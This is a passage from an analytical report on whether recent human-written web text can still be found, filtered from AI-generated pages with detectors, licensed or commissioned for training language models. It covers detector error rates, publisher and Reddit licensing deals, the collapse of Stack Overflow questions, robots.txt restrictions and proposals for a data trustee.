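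It also shows a problem with the usual advice to give human data extra weight. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) found that weighting real and synthetic data separately works much better than pooling them. To do this, a developer has to know which text is real, and text from before ChatGPT is the easiest to be sure of. But giving old text extra weight increases a without changing b. In the second row of the table, replacing model output with old text to raise the old share from 10 to 20 percent moves the model from 42.7 to 40.8 percent, further from the present figure of 52.

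## How much usable human text the present web still holds

A developer can give new human text more weight only after finding it among machine-written pages. The first and third premises of the argument for old text are that machines now write much new text and that nobody can reliably remove it from a corpus.

Estimates of how much web text machines write vary widely. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives the lowest, 10 percent of English pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives 24 percent for pages in all languages, and *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives 35 percent among new websites. The highest, 50 percent of new articles, comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies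 appear in search results.

| Study | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same, but only those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages from newly archived websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
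| Graphite | English articles with a date in early 2026 | 50% |

### Why the estimates differ

Pew's two figures differ because only one includes old pages. A crawl from July 2026 contains pages from 2009, which no chatbot could have written. The 35 percent figure excludes such pages, but it covers only the small minority of pages that carry a date.

Dolezal and colleagues sampled addresses from the Internet Archive, one per site, and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each address's earliest saved copy. A plumber's new website therefore counted as much as a national newspaper's. This probably raised their estimate of the share of AI writing, because Visokay and colleagues found more of it on obscure sites. Visokay's team ranked sites by PageRank, a score that depends on how many well-linked sites link to them. The AI-written share was 11.6 percent in the top tier, some 900 sites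 such as WordPress.org, Yahoo and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent in the bottom tier, which contains nine tenths of all sites.

Graphite kept only pages whose code labels them as articles. Publishers add that label largely to help search engines, so the sample probably overrepresents sites written for search traffic. Edited publications have much less AI writing. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It found signs of AI in roughly 9 percent, mostly at small local papers.

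The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth in the share of all pages sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. If half of all new pages are machine-written, the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages replace old ones, but that alone can't make the rise speed up. Either AI writing is still spreading on pages other than articles, such as shop listings, or owners are replacing old pages more quickly.

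The gap between Pew and Visokay is the hardest to explain, because both teams ran the same free detector, Open Pangram, on Common Crawl pages from neighbouring months. For pages entirely in English, Visokay's figure is 32.8 percent, more than three times Pew's 10 percent. Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. They estimate that it detects about 72.5 percent of fully AI-written English text. Applying that rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate to Pew's data raises its figure to about 13 percent. Visokay and colleagues also excluded the 42 percent of captures with too little text, such as login pages. If Pew's sample had as many of these and the detector flagged none of them, the corrected share among the remaining pages would be about 22 percent. Pew also ran the detector on all the text on each page, including menus,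 which may have diluted the signs of AI writing.

The 24 percent estimate is less certain than its published range of 22.9 to 24.4 suggests. Visokay and colleagues could only test how much AI writing their main detector, Open Pangram, misses on collections of labelled text, not on real web pages. In languages other than English, it caught 36 percent of the AI texts in the test, so correcting for missed texts makes the estimated AI share nearly three times the share flagged. Those texts came from models of around 2023, and the detector may do better or worse with newer ones. The researchers also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but by their own analysis it was hardly better than chance at telling AI pages from human ones on the web, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram.

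All four studies used some version of Pangram's software, and the company supported three of them with money, credits or access. Only Graphite also used other companies' detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero. All three detectors showed a similar trend, which is the best available sign that the rise is not caused by one product's errors.

The first premise is therefore about right for new pages, since machines write or edit perhaps a third to a half of them, but it is wrong for the web as a whole, where people wrote most of the pages.

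### How much recent human writing remains

By a rough estimate from Pew's figures, about 19 percent of English pages are both human-written and newer than ChatGPT. AI pages make up 10 percent of all English pages and 35 percent of recent ones. If nearly all AI pages are recent, then about 29 percent of English pages are recent, and subtracting the AI pages leaves 19 percent.

Visokay's 32.8 percent can't be combined with Pew's 35 percent in this way, because 94 percent of English pages would have to be newer than ChatGPT. With Graphite's 50 percent instead, about 66 percent would be newer, and humans would have written half of those. So between a fifth and a third of English pages are probably human writing from after ChatGPT's release.

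An average crawl contains 1.59 billion pages with enough text, and about 36 percent of them are entirely in English. A fifth to a third of those English pages is 110 to 190 million pages, or roughly 190 to 330 billion tokens at the average page length that Villalobos and colleagues assume. If 10 to 40 percent of the text is good enough to train on, as they also assume, one crawl yields 20 to 130 billion usable tokens of recent human English. That is small compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use for pretraining, but substantial for updating a model. Other crawls add more, though many of their pages are repeats.

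### Written by AI or edited by it

These estimates mostly combine pages that a model wrote with pages that a person wrote and a model revised. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a news report on Graphite's figures, points out that many articles are no longer purely human-written or purely AI-written. Graphite's detectors classified few articles as mixtures, with Pangram finding AI-assisted text in 1.9 percent and GPTZero labelling 6.4 percent as mixed. Most of the articles they flagged therefore seem to be entirely machine-written, although Graphite did not test whether the detectors recognise an AI draft that a person has rewritten.

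Visokay and colleagues used a better test of mixed writing, 258 English texts that people wrote with a language model. The model had produced 77 percent of the tokens in the typical text. Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of these texts and Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Pangram's detectors also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words, so a filter built on them would remove some writing that is mainly human.

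Whether a chatbot's edits matter depends on what the developer wants from the text. If a nurse describes a new hospital procedure and has a chatbot tidy the grammar, the facts still come from the nurse. A model can learn about the procedure from the account, but the account is poor evidence of how often nurses use a particular word.

### Measuring a detector's errors on old pages

To correct a detector's count, researchers need to know how often it flags human writing. If F is the share of pages flagged, e the share of human pages wrongly flagged, and s the share of AI pages caught, the true share of AI pages is

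(F − e) / (s − e)

Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of pages as AI text and catches 72.5 percent of AI-written pages. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of human pages, the true share of AI-written pages is 26.6 percent. If it wrongly flags 4.5 percent, the true share is 22.8 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model to make the same kind of correction.

They measured e on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before 2022, treating every flag as a mistake. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1 percent of the human English in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages in the snapshots and 28.5 percent of the pages that mix English with another language. A test collection of tidy essays and news stories would not have revealed these higher rates, because it lacks the menus, templates and half-translated text of ordinary web pages. Measuring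 them takes a large sample of such pages from a time when few can have come from a chatbot.

Date stamps are a poor substitute for a frozen corpus. Graphite tested its detectors on 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022, and the detectors flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent as AI-generated. The articles came from Common Crawl data of March 2026, so owners may have rewritten some of them after the listed date, and a few of the flags counted as false positives may be correct.

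Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages to check that the free version's flags were mistakes. It flagged two pages, neither of them among the 1,593 that the free version had flagged. This is strong evidence that the old crawls contain little chatbot prose, but weaker evidence about text from earlier language models. When Dolezal and colleagues tested the previous version of the commercial detector, it failed to recognise text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, two models of an older type that only continue a passage rather than follow instructions. If the new version has the same weakness, it would miss text from the original GPT-3.

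Old pages also can't be used to measure how often a detector mistakes human writing from 2026 for machine text. If people now use more of the phrases that chatbots use often, detectors will wrongly flag more human writing. Visokay and colleagues allow for such a shift, but the size they allow for is an assumption.

### Filtering a crawl

Suppose 24 of every 100 pages contain AI writing, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human pages. Removing every flagged page leaves 2.4 AI pages and about 75 human ones, so about 3 percent of the remaining pages contain AI writing. By this example, the third premise is false.

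The error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured are less favourable. The table applies these rates to their estimates for August 2026, on the assumption that the detector catches the same share of AI text on bilingual pages as on English ones. For the other languages, the generous assumption is that the detector never flags human text as AI.

| Pages | Detector | AI pages caught | Human pages lost | AI share before | AI share after |
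|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Open Pangram | 72.5% | 4.5% | 32.8% | 12% |
| English and another language | Open Pangram | 72.5% | 28.5% | 20.2% | 9% |
| No English | Open Pangram | 36.3% | none | 17.0% | 12% |
| English only | Pangram 4 | 87% | almost none | 32.8% | 6% |

After filtering with the free detector, an eighth of the remaining English pages still contain AI writing. Among bilingual pages, this detector removes about 23 human pages for every 15 AI pages. The commercial detector does much better, but it is priced by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could afford it only for small samples. Using it to filter trillions of tokens would be very expensive.

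Graphite's results are more encouraging. It had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the three detectors missed between 0.07 and 2 percent of them on average. At those rates, only about 1 percent of the articles that passed a filter would be AI-written. But these were complete, unedited articles, which are easier to recognise than text reworked by a person or written to evade detection.

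A developer can therefore remove most machine writing from a crawl, at least in English. That is often enough, since model output seems to do little harm in a mainly human mixture. The third premise holds best for languages other than English, where the free detector barely changes the mixture. Pangram 4 detected 71 percent of the AI texts in those languages, about twice as many as the free detector, so better tools may solve part of the problem.

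The choice of detector affects which human writing a filter removes by mistake. Among old English pages, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of those on .com addresses and 2.2 percent of those on .edu addresses, which mostly belong to American universities. Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0 percent on .com and 4.9 percent on .edu. Open Pangram made most of its mistakes on long pages and on the best-connected sites, while Binoculars made most of its mistakes on short pages. Open Pangram's mistakes also tended to fall on the same sites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates. A filter could therefore remove nearly everything from one site and leave other sites intact. Because web pages rarely record an author's first language, these figures cannot show whether the detectors wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often.

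Wrongly flagging human text as AI-generated removes only one page among billions from a training corpus, but it can have serious consequences for a writer. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put that year's winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had attributed nearly all of it to AI. The author denied using AI. A detector whose error rate is acceptable for cleaning a web crawl can't settle a case like this.

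Quality filters cannot replace a detector. Some site owners run a program called Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of two 2025 crawls in FineWeb for 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured. One had got through all the cleaning. It included a nonsensical sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, but the language filter correctly classified it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. One page among 443 million documents does no harm, but nonsense this obvious should have been easy to catch.

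### Whether newer crawls train worse models

A developer may not need to filter if models trained on recent crawls do just as well. In 2024 Hugging Face, the company that made FineWeb, trained two models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters and learned from 27 billion tokens. Some snapshots produced much worse models than others, and the researchers could not establish why. The most recent snapshots produced good models, although phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", had become far more common in them since early 2023. The researchers concluded that machine-written text did not seem to do drastic harm and might help, but they were not sure this would hold for much larger training runs.

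The web these studies tested contained little AI writing. In early 2024, Pew's detector flagged under 4 percent of .com pages, and Visokay and colleagues put the true figure at 7 percent, compared with 29.5 percent in August 2026. Yan and colleagues' models with cutoff years up to 2024 also show no decline on general tests. These results are evidence against the idea that a small amount of chatbot text ruins a crawl, but they can't show what happens when a third of the English pages contain it.

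Dolezal and colleagues found that new pages were more similar in meaning and more positive in tone in months with more AI writing. Pairs of AI pages had an average similarity of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is a third higher, but both values are close to zero. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI writing and either factual errors or uniformity of style. They compared monthly averages over less than three years, so anything else that rose steadily in that time would also correlate with these changes.

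A detector can also be useful without deleting anything. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used one to decide how often a model should see each passage. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the passage, its chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1 and sets how strongly the method favours human text. With b = 1, a passage that is 10 percent likely to be machine-written comes up nine times as often as one that is 90 percent likely. With b = 2, it comes up 81 times as often. A doubtful passage still has some chance of selection, so an error by the detector rarely removes human writing completely.

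Drayson and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with 117 and 360 million parameters. Over nine rounds, they fine-tuned each model on text from a pool of Wikipedia articles and the previous round's output, without giving the method labels to separate the two. When half the pool was human text, models trained on all of it got worse, while models trained on the weighted selection did not. The selection worked slightly better than the human text alone, so some of the model output was useful. Compared with using the whole pool, the selection lowered perplexity by 1.5 to 26 percent, depending on the model and how it generated text.

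The weights depend on the detector's accuracy. The detector was about 95 percent accurate on the kinds of text it was trained on, but only 86 percent accurate on subjects and a model outside its training data. The experiments also used very small models, fine-tuning instead of pretraining, and the same human articles in every round. They show that an imperfect detector can prevent decline in a training loop, but not that it can find enough recent human text to keep a model current.

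### Choosing text by its source

A developer can select sites where AI writing is rare instead of judging each page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI writing appears on 5.8 percent of pages at .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies, and 6.1 percent of pages at .edu addresses. Pew's uncorrected figures are about 1 percent for each. By Visokay's estimates, unfiltered pages from these sites are about as likely to contain AI writing as English pages in general are after filtering with the commercial detector.

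But .edu and .gov pages are scarce. In Pew's 2026 samples, .com pages outnumbered the two combined by about 18 to 1. Relying on them would also favour American institutions and formal prose. They would supply tax rules, course descriptions and research news, but little about how a teenager talks or why a young worker fears losing a job.

Wikipedia covers more subjects, and its software stores every revision with the time it was saved. A developer can therefore tell which sentences are newer than November 2022, which is impossible for most of the web. Wikipedia's volunteers also delete articles that they judge to be raw chatbot output, but they have to recognise it first, so they catch careless use more often than careful use. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of new English articles. Its researchers set two detectors to flag only 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5, so they could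 treat the share flagged in new articles as a minimum for the share written by machines.

Scholarly papers contain much new knowledge, but their prose is less reliably human. Some researchers estimate AI use across papers, without judging individual ones, by measuring how far the frequencies of certain words have moved from their levels in older text. Visokay and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to edit their manuscript for readability. They define AI-generated text to include text revised by a language model, so parts of their paper would count as AI-generated.

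Informal writing, where new slang and ordinary opinions are most likely to appear, is the hardest to replace. It is missing from the estimates because many large social platforms block Common Crawl, and because Visokay and colleagues excluded anything under 500 characters, which rules out most individual comments and reviews. It is also scarce on the sites with the least AI text, and it is often too short to check with a detector, since Open Pangram needs at least 50 words to judge a text.

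### Whether people now write like chatbots

People who read chatbot answers every day may pick up the chatbots' words and use them in text they write alone. A detector that correctly labels this text as human-written would not reveal the influence.

Pew counted features typical of chatbot writing in its samples of English pages. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, commas before the last item in a list from 34 to 56, the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" from 0.9 to 2.4, and typical AI words such as "delve" and "testament" from 11.9 to 26.0.

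These counts are weak evidence that people have changed their habits, because they include the AI pages. Those pages could account for all the extra em dashes if each had about one per hundred words, and Pew's example of chatbot prose has two in about seventy. Most of the rise in AI words came within 2023, when they went from 11.9 to 21.4 while the share of .com pages flagged rose by only about one percentage point. For the additional AI pages to cause that jump, one in every twelve of their words would have had to be an AI word. People can hardly have doubled their own use of these words in a few months either, so the mix of pages in the samples probably changed. Recordings of unscripted conversation would be a better test, since people rarely have a chatbot at hand while they talk.

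If people do pick up chatbot habits, their writing becomes less independent of the models. The calculation in the previous section can show by how much. Suppose again that the old text is a share a of the training data and the fresh human text a share b, but that people now take a fraction c of what they write from the model. The model then settles at

m = (a × μ_old + b × (1 − c) × μ_now) / (a + b × (1 − c))

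where μ_now is the average in what people write without the model's influence. The fresh text works as if there were less of it. With 10 percent old text, 5 percent fresh text and c at one fifth, the result is the same as with 4 percent fresh text, and the model settles at 42.0 percent instead of 42.7. Influenced text is therefore still useful unless people take everything from the model.

Text by people who have picked up chatbots' language may also be exactly what the developer needs. If English speakers now say "delve" more often, a model that learns this is right about current English, whatever the cause. But the text is less useful as an outside check on the model, because an error that people have copied from chatbots will look like independent confirmation. Knowing that a person typed every word does not remove this risk. Asking how the person uses chatbots would help, and a developer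 can still find many people who do not use them.

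## Licensing and commissioning new human writing

A developer who can't find enough recent human text on the web can pay for it by commissioning new writing, licensing what publishers and forums produce, or recording conversations. To replace the frozen corpus, the purchased text would have to match its volume and coverage, and the developer would have to be as sure that it came from people as they are with the older text.

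### What a trillion tokens would cost

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. They chose assumptions that kept the estimate low to show that developers owe writers a great deal even so.

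Under the same assumptions, a trillion tokens of new text would cost $1.6 billion. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion English words, at the usual ratio of three words to four tokens. Someone who writes 30 words a minute produces 1,800 an hour, so the work would take 417 million hours. Finishing within a year would take about 208,000 people working 2,000 hours each.

| Terms | Cost of a trillion tokens | People needed for a year |
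|---|---|---|
| 1,800 words an hour at $3.85 | $1.6 billion | 208,000 |
| 500 words an hour at $20 | $30 billion | 750,000 |
| What the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost per word | $600 billion | unknown |

The middle row is a guess at the terms for ordinary, considered prose. The last row uses Kandpal and Raffel's check of their own method. Under their assumptions, the encyclopedia's 40 million words would cost $85,560, but the 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word.

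Replacing a reserve of 10 trillion tokens would cost ten times as much, between $16 billion and $6 trillion. The richest companies could afford the lowest figure, but it assumes people typing at full speed for $3.85 an hour, and their text would hardly be worth training on. Kandpal and Raffel found that even at that speed and wage, the training data for many recent models would cost more than $10 billion. GPT-4's data would cost 300 times as much as its training run, and for three of the ten organisations they examined, the data would cost more than a year's revenue.

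### What licences buy

Licensed text is much cheaper than commissioned text because the publisher has already paid the writers. According to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*, Meta pays News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, up to $50 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported at the end of November that Meta had also signed a deal with the publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*. Meta already had deals with CNN, Fox News and USA Today.

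These deals don't necessarily supply new text for training. Under the News Corp agreement, Meta can use current articles in its AI products and train on the archives, which means much of the training text it is paying for is old. The Washington Post's 2025 agreement lets ChatGPT show summaries and quotations, and Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that the agreement doesn't mention training. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who has logged 99 such deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By his count, training is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 percent of deals, while retrieval is catching up.

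That shift makes sense because a newsroom produces so little text. The French news agency AFP licenses its daily output of 2,300 stories in six languages to the AI company Mistral. If the average story has 500 words, that is about 560 million tokens a year, and it would take nearly 1,800 agencies of that size to produce a trillion. AFP's stories are far more useful for retrieval than for training.

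Licences also cover few publishers. According to Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*, only a small percentage have the clout to make deals with the largest AI companies. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, has arranged for its 2,200 members to sell content through an intermediary called Bria, which pays them according to how often its business clients' AI systems use it. This deal, too, is for retrieval. A developer who bought every available licence would have plenty of national news and lifestyle journalism, but much less local reporting and hardly any private conversation.

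Forums come closer to ordinary speech. Reddit licenses its posts to Google for about $60 million a year and to OpenAI for an estimated $70 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Stock Plunges After Hours On S&P 500 Exclusion*. On the middle terms in the table above, $60 million would buy only 2 billion tokens of commissioned prose. Both licences were due for renewal in 2026, and Wells Fargo analysts forecast that their combined value could rise to $550 million a year. But Reddit announced no new data licences in its summer results, and its shares had their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). In the following quarter, Reddit earned $48 million of its $895 million revenue from sources other than advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*.

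The same Wells Fargo analysts believe that the licences slow the growth of Reddit's audience, because people can now get its content from a chatbot. If they are right, selling the text could eventually reduce how much people write on Reddit.

### Experts, speakers and chatbot users

Developers already pay for some new human work. Specialised firms recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers and grade chatbots' answers. Mercor, one of the largest, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of $1 to $50 an hour for labelling work. At $50 an hour, Mercor's daily payments would buy 30,000 hours of work. If the experts spent all that time typing at 30 words a minute, they would need 38 years to produce a trillion tokens, and they actually spend much of their time grading. Their work is valuable for teaching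 a model how to do a task, but it can't supply most of the text needed for pretraining.

An hour of speech at 150 words a minute yields about 12,000 tokens, five times as many as an hour of typing at the speed Kandpal and Raffel use. They list spoken text among the sources that open collections have barely used. Kelly makes a similar point about video and says that models have not run out of material. Recordings would add slang and unrehearsed opinions, which licensed journalism lacks, but they contain few of the explanations, proofs and program listings that models learn from in writing. Software also has to transcribe the recordings, and it can make errors or insert words, as it can with scanned books.

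The largest new source is probably what people type to chatbots. If each of the roughly 65 million American adults who use a chatbot daily typed 100 words a day, an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, they would produce a trillion tokens in about four months. Not all of the words are their own, because people also paste in emails, web pages and earlier chatbot answers. Requests also cover a narrow range of writing and are rarely essays.

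Outsiders can collect only a small part of what people write to chatbots. Kandpal and Raffel mention WildChat, a public set of about a million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. Chatbot companies have far more conversations, along with users' ratings of the answers.

### Volunteers who stop writing

Much of the best text in a pre-LLM corpus came from people who answered strangers' questions without pay. The programming forum Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It received 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). The true fall is probably steeper, because the counts omit deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete older ones.

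Chatbots can't be the only cause, since the number of monthly questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. But the later drop, from about 109,000 questions a month to 4,000 in three years, was much faster than the earlier one.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of questions disappeared by having an AI system grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly to track changes in questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. They conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes.

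The share of advanced questions rose, but their number collapsed. If the Python percentages hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86 percent, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, and basic questions fell by about 99 percent. A frozen corpus already has plenty of basic questions about old software, so the loss that matters is in questions about new libraries, which it lacks.

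Stack Overflow's management replied in October 2026 that models are still trained on the site's content and that developers visit it to check AI answers. The reply, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), also describes a new exchange where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions. The exchange may be useful, but it will not be a source of human writing.

Other volunteers have kept writing. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit groups that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 groups about hobbies such as knitting. Between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice groups rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby groups. They should have fallen if people were taking their questions to ChatGPT, and the data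 rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

Earlier studies had reported declines of 8 to 25 percent on Reddit and Stack Overflow. To see how such results might arise, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when it could have had no effect. They found differences between types of group as large as the published effects, because some groups had been growing and others shrinking for years. For example, an 18 percent fall in groups for idle curiosity exactly continued the earlier trend.

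They also checked whether machine-written posts were hiding a drop in human ones. By 2024 and 2025, the share of machine-written posts had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice groups than in the hobby groups. That comparison doesn't measure how much AI writing there is on Reddit overall, and the detectors could barely recognise comments written by some newer models. Still, Stack Overflow's collapse seems to be an extreme case rather than typical of forums. A developer can probably still license current human advice.

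### Pages closed to crawlers

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The file can't enforce the request, but tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites. Of those sites, 10.6 percent disallowed OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5 percent disallowed Common Crawl's. Among the thousand most popular sites, a quarter disallowed OpenAI's training crawler.

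The restrictions affect the mix of available text as well as the amount. The table shows the share of news sites that exclude OpenAI's training crawler, grouped by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets.

| News sites | Share that exclude the crawler |
|---|---|
| High factual quality | 55.4% |
| Low factual quality | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
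| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

A developer who respects these files therefore gets more partisan and less reliable news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb's text from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose slightly between 2020 and 2025, from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. They don't claim that the restrictions caused the rise, and sites may have changed in popularity or output over the same period. They also found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb that scored well for educational value rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to an average of 9.7 percent since.

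More than 20 percent of the text that FineWeb-Edu drew from popular sites before 2024 came from addresses that now exclude Common Crawl. Some of those pages are still online, but a newcomer who respects the owners' wishes can't collect them. Old crawls would therefore be useful even if machine writing weren't a concern. But the owners might have objected earlier if they had known what the copies were for, so using those crawls raises a question of consent. Robots.txt may also understate the owners' objections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a study in which it restricted only 5 percent of C4, while websites' terms of service restricted 45 percent.

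### Whether paid writers do the writing

A contract identifies who supplied a text, but that person may have used a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by paying people on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using a detector trained for this task and keystroke records that showed who pasted text in, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

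In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and others tried to discourage workers from using language models. About 30 percent of workers used one when the instructions didn't mention them. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, reduced that share by about half. But workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries containing fewer of the essential terms.

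If models still write about 15 percent of commissioned texts, those texts include a larger share of AI writing than an English crawl filtered with the best commercial detector, where about 6 percent of pages contain any. The comparison is rough, because the 15 percent figure comes from summaries, a task people often give to chatbots, and both rates will have changed since 2023. But paying for text clearly does not guarantee that a person wrote it. Payment by the word would make the problem worse, because a worker could use a chatbot to earn an hour's pay in a minute.

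People also use language models to answer surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people on a popular platform for research participants, and 34 percent said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers also compared models' answers with a baseline of human answers from three studies conducted before ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups, so undetected use would make the public seem kinder and more united than it is.

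The attention checks that surveys use to catch careless people and simple bots don't catch a determined cheat. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8 percent of them. A panel chosen at random from postal addresses excludes most fake respondents because nobody can volunteer for it, but its members can still consult a chatbot.

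The strongest check that new text is human is to be present when it is produced. A person who writes in a supervised room without a phone, or who talks to an interviewer face to face, can't easily use a model. Text collected this way is more certainly human than an average page from 2021, which may be a machine translation. But the developer has to pay for supervision with every new text, whereas one reliable capture date rules out later chatbot text in millions of old pages at almost no cost.

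### Who may use the old text

Burden and colleagues argue that companies that hold old text have a lasting advantage over newcomers because that text is hard to replace. They point in particular to platforms that handled people's emails, messages and documents before 2022. Established chatbot companies also learn from their users' ratings, which improves the product and attracts more users.

They propose a "data trustee", perhaps an international organisation, that would store the remaining pre-2022 data and keep adding text it could verify as human. They think even data from 2024 may be clean enough. Developers would pay a fee based on the commercial importance of the training, while non-commercial research might be free. Some of the money would go to the main contributors. For sensitive data, they suggest federated learning, in which a model trains where the data is stored and only the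 resulting parameter changes leave.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that current law gives newcomers little help. Under European competition law, a company seeking access to another's data must show that the holder dominates a market and that its refusal to share hinders competition without good justification. The holder can defend its refusal by citing copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Such cases take years, and a young company that depends on investors can seldom afford one. Germany introduced a rule tailored to data access in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. If the newcomer won, the court would still have to decide whether to order a copy of the data, a connection to it or only federated learning.

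Thieves could steal private messages from a central store, or someone could deliberately contaminate the one collection that everyone trusts. Federated learning does not fully protect privacy either, because a model can memorise parts of its training data.

Fees based on the value of each text would also be hard to set. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in comments to regulators that a model learns from billions of inputs, so the value of any one of them may be impossible to determine and is probably tiny. Kandpal and Raffel, who favour paying writers, agree that this value is hard to determine. To measure one text's contribution exactly, a developer would have to train the model again without it. This is a good objection to paying each author according to value. A trustee could still charge developers a simple access fee, but the division of the proceeds among authors would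 be arbitrary.

The advantage of holding old text should fade for software, slang and opinion, but persist for mathematics, history and small languages with little new writing. Newcomers can already download Common Crawl's old snapshots, so they mainly lack private data and the pages that Common Crawl missed.

The companies with the most popular chatbots have a different and growing advantage, because they constantly receive current human text, and the richest can also buy licences. A trustee that held only pre-2022 data would not reduce that advantage. Burden and colleagues' wider proposal would partly address it by having the trustee keep collecting data and by requiring popular AI platforms to let rivals offer services on them and gather their own feedback. Over time, this access for rivals may matter more than the archive.

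### Where a small collection is enough

A supervised collection is affordable if it only needs to be the size of a reference set. On the middle terms in the table, 100 million tokens of new prose would cost $3 million and occupy 75 writers for a year. Speech would be cheaper. If 10,000 people each talked for an hour at 150 words a minute, they would produce about 120 million tokens, and paying them $20 an hour would cost $200,000. Recruiting, interviewing and transcribing would probably cost several times that, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of one large news licence.

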